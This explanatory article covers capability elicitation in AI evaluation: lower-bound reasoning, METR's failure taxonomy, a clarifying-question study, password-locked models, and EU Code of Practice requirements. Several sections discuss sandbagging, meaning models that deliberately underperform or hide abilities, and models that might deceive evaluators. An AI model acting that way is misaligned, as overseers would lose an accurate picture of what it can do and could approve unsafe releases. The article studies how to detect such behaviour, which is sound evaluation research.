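To show that a model can do a task, an evaluator needs only one prompt under which it reliably succeeds. To show that it can't, the evaluator would have to know that every reasonable prompt fails. Let 𝒫 be all the prompts that someone might realistically use, and *s*(*p*) the model's true score under prompt *p*. If the evaluator has tried *p*₁ to *p*ₘ, then

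$$\max_{p\in\mathcal{P}} s(p)\;\ge\;\max\big(s(p_1),\dots,s(p_m)\big)$$

The best score found with any of the prompts tried is a lower bound on what the model can do. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a hidden ability and an absent one can look identical from the model's behaviour alone.

The formula uses true scores, which evaluators can only estimate. If 68 of 100 test answers pass, the evaluator can be about 95% confident that the true rate is at least 60%. This assumes that the evaluator chose the prompt using different questions.

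Failures are still evidence. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has some ability, and that a serious prompt would bring it out 60% of the time if it were there. After three failures, the chance that the model has the ability falls to

$$\frac{0.5\times 0.4^3}{0.5\times 0.4^3+0.5}\approx 6\%$$

But this calculation assumes the three attempts are independent. If all three prompts failed because the same token limit cut off the answer, the second and third failures add no information, and the chance is still about 29%. Failures on three very different prompts are therefore much better evidence than failures on thirty paraphrases of one prompt.

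Some decisions require assurance that a model won't do better in use than it did in testing. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* sets out the assumptions this requires. The testers must be at least as capable as the people they stand in for. The conditions of use must stay the same, or the evaluator must repeat the tests as prompting methods improve. The model also mustn't underperform in the test for reasons that could disappear in use. For example, it might be averse to the task, imitate how a person would answer instead of doing its best, or underperform deliberately (sandbagging). The best test score provides no evidence for any of these assumptions, so the evaluator has to support them separately.

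### METR's three types of failure

METR has proposed a way to estimate how much better a model could do with moderate further effort. Under its guidelines, evaluators first improve their methods on the development tasks. They then sort the remaining failures into three types and treat each type differently on the test tasks.

| Type | Example | On development tasks | On test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
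| Easily fixed ("spurious") | A bug cuts off the task instructions | Fix every one | Fix and rerun, repair the run and continue, or count it as a success |
| Real | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept | Make a serious effort to fix it | Leave it as a failure |
| Trade-off | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Look for a fix that works across tasks, or decide to treat it as easily fixed | Leave it as a failure, or treat it as easily fixed if that was the decision |

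The evaluator can stop working on the development tasks after dealing with all the easily fixed failures and all the other major types of failure. If new types keep appearing, dealing with the five most important is enough.

An attentive person should be able to spot and correct an easily fixed failure without expert knowledge. The failure should recur in the same direction, such as always stopping too early, and its fix should work on nearly all tasks. A real failure has no obvious fix, while a trade-off has one that works for some tasks but may cause problems on others.

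If a model knows the glue's drying time but leaves it out, a general instruction to give times and quantities may easily fix the failure. If the model doesn't know the time, the failure counts as real under METR's scheme, because no single piece of text could supply the missing facts for every task.

Counting a failed run as a success can also raise the estimate above anything the model has achieved. Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 tasks and fails 12 in easily fixed ways. Counting those 12 as passes gives 72%, but some might have failed again for another reason after the fix. Rerunning them takes more work but gives a sounder lower bound, because it is based on actual results.

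The result depends heavily on the evaluator's judgment about which failures are easy to fix, so METR recommends that an outsider review the failed runs and, ideally, that another team try to beat the final score. METR acknowledged that it had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way or confirmed that the three types behave as it expected. The scheme is a sensible way to examine failures, but it has not been shown to predict how much a model will improve.

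### A prompt that made a model ask questions

Failures can be hard to classify, as a recent experiment shows. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested whether models ask for missing information before they answer. They took complete requests from users of a commercial assistant and removed information in two stages. For example, they removed the goal from "Help me summarize this article into five bullet points focusing on the economic implications" by changing "summarize" to "work on". They then removed the details, which left "Help me work on this article."

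GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro asked a clarifying question for at most 10.8% of either type of vague request. Two people who checked a sample thought that at least 96% of the requests needed one, although they had also seen the complete versions, which made the gaps easier to notice.

Zhang and colleagues then gave Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, a system prompt that encouraged it to ask questions. They also trained a version of the model to ask useful questions. The table shows the percentage of requests for which each version asked a question, out of 250 requests of each type.

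| Version of Qwen3.5-27B | Goal missing | Goal and details missing | Complete request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| With the added prompt | 38.4 | 47.2 | 42.8 |
| With training | 88.4 | 91.2 | 5.2 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude from the prompt's effect that the ability was already in the model's weights but suppressed. One prompt raised the rate of asking in the first column by almost 37 points, which seems to support this, but there is no good evidence that the model could distinguish complete requests from those with a missing goal. The prompted model asked about complete requests slightly more often, and the gap of 4.4 points is about one standard error. A model that asked a question 40% of the time, regardless of the request, would get similar results.

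The gain therefore shows that the model can ask questions when encouraged to, which there was little reason to doubt, but not that it can judge when a question is needed. The premise about the score fails in this experiment because the rate of asking on vague requests measures only half of that skill.

The prompt did have some benefit when both the goal and the details were missing. The score for how well the final answer covered what the user wanted rose from 0.38 to 0.50. For complete requests, the score was almost the same without the prompt (0.58) as with it (0.59). The needless questions didn't make those answers worse, but they would have wasted a real user's time.

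Under METR's scheme, using the prompt to fix the model's failure to ask is a trade-off, because the prompt caused a new problem on complete requests. The failure looks easy to fix at first because an attentive person could spot it and the original model nearly always erred in the same direction, by answering too soon. An evaluator who tested only vague requests would miss the new problem and might wrongly count the failures as successes.

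Training worked much better, but it used a large set of examples built from 4,680 requests, with candidate questions written by another model, so it may have taught a new skill rather than brought out one the model already had. The improvement carried over only partly to a separate set of ambiguous factual questions, where the rate of asking rose from 1.1% to 16.3%. Zhang and colleagues report the added prompt's effect only for Qwen3.5-27B, so a stronger model might follow the same prompt with better judgment.

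### Abilities that researchers hid on purpose

With an ordinary model, nobody knows for certain which abilities a prompt has failed to bring out. Researchers get around this by hiding an ability themselves. They train a model to do well at a task only when the prompt contains a password, then test whether other methods can recover the ability without the password.

Fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) has generally been more reliable than prompting. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) found that a few high-quality examples were often enough to recover the hidden ability, even when they came from a narrow subject area. In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues also used models deliberately made harder to unlock. Prompting recovered these models' ability to answer multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning recovered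 their ability to write code. The researchers recommend fine-tuning wherever possible.

In later work, editing a model's internal activity worked as well as fine-tuning for multiple-choice questions on 11 locked models, according to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026). Fine-tuning was still the most widely used method in November 2026, according to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026).

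These experiments are strong evidence that prompts can fail to bring out an ability that is fully present. They don't show how often this happens in ordinary models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that learned on their own to hide an ability. Fine-tuning may therefore look more dependable in these tests than it would be against such models.

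Fine-tuning also raises the question of whether the examples taught the model something new. In the password experiments, the researchers know that the ability was there. In other cases, Donoway and colleagues propose measuring how much information the model absorbs from its training examples:

$$\text{EDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\ell_i-L_{\text{test}}\big]$$

Here ℓᵢ is the model's prediction error on example *i* just before it trains on that example, and *L*_test is the finished model's average error on new examples, both in bits. Suppose a model's error falls from 1 bit to 0.1 as it trains on 1,000 yes/no examples. If the error stays at 1 bit for the first five examples and then drops straight to 0.1, the sum is 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 bits. If it falls evenly over all 1,000, the sum is about 450 bits.

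The sudden drop suggests that training brought out something the model could nearly do already, while the gradual one looks more like the model learning something new. But a model may also improve quickly at first just by learning the answer format, so the measure needs careful interpretation. Donoway and colleagues developed it with mathematical arguments and simple artificial examples, so their work alone doesn't show that the measure can classify abilities in a frontier model.

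### How much effort an evaluation needs

In the European Union, how much effort developers put into elicitation is now partly a regulatory matter. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes one way for developers to meet their obligations under the AI Act, which is binding. According to the European Commission, the Code is voluntary, and its safety and security chapter concerns only a few providers of the most advanced models. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models on August 2, 2026, and sent its first formal requests for information on August 24.

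The *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces on its website, calls for "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation" when developers test for large-scale risks. Their methods should minimize both under-elicitation and the chance that the model deceives the evaluators. The chapter lists prompt engineering as one method, alongside fine-tuning, tools and extra computation. At a minimum, developers must match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario they are assessing, and the conditions in which they expect people to use it.

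The chapter also addresses more mundane causes of low scores, such as software bugs and refusals that make a model look less able than it is. Evaluation teams should have enough engineering support to find these problems, and they should receive information about the model, including its system prompt where appropriate. At least 20 business days is suitable for most evaluations.

These standards apply to severe risks, where under-elicitation is dangerous because a developer might release a model after a falsely reassuring low score, and users might then find a better prompt. This is more likely when a model has many users. If one user in 10,000 would come up with a prompt that brings out some ability, the chance that at least one of 100,000 independent users does so is more than 99.99%. It is therefore hard to be sure that no user of a popular product would recreate the conditions of a test.

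The opposite mistake is to present a score from unusual conditions as a description of ordinary use. Suppose a team of engineers spends a month on a prompt for bicycle repairs, generates eight answers to each question and has a mechanic pick the best. The result may show what the model can contribute to an expert team, but it is a poor predictor of how well the model would serve a beginner who asks one question and can't tell a good answer from a bad one. The AI Security Institute makes a similar point about misuse. The same model can be much more useful to one person than to another because people differ in their skill at elicitation, their knowledge of the subject and the computing power they can afford.

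Heavy elicitation is usually better when testing for severe risks, because underestimating the model could do far more harm than taking an unnecessary precaution. For advice on which chatbot to use, testing with the product's normal settings is more informative. An evaluator who can run both tests should report both scores and describe the effort behind each, so readers can judge which one applies to them.

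More effort also makes an evaluation more burdensome. In a *Science* paper summarized in the European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026), Mougan, Morlock and colleagues from the AI Office and the Commission's research centre, writing in a personal capacity, propose three criteria for deciding whether an evaluation is worth its burden. It should provide enough information about a specific risk, a less burdensome evaluation should not be able to provide comparable information, and the information should justify the burden. By these criteria, another month of prompt revisions is reasonable if a higher score could change the decision to release a model, but harder to justify if a day of fine-tuning would reveal as much.
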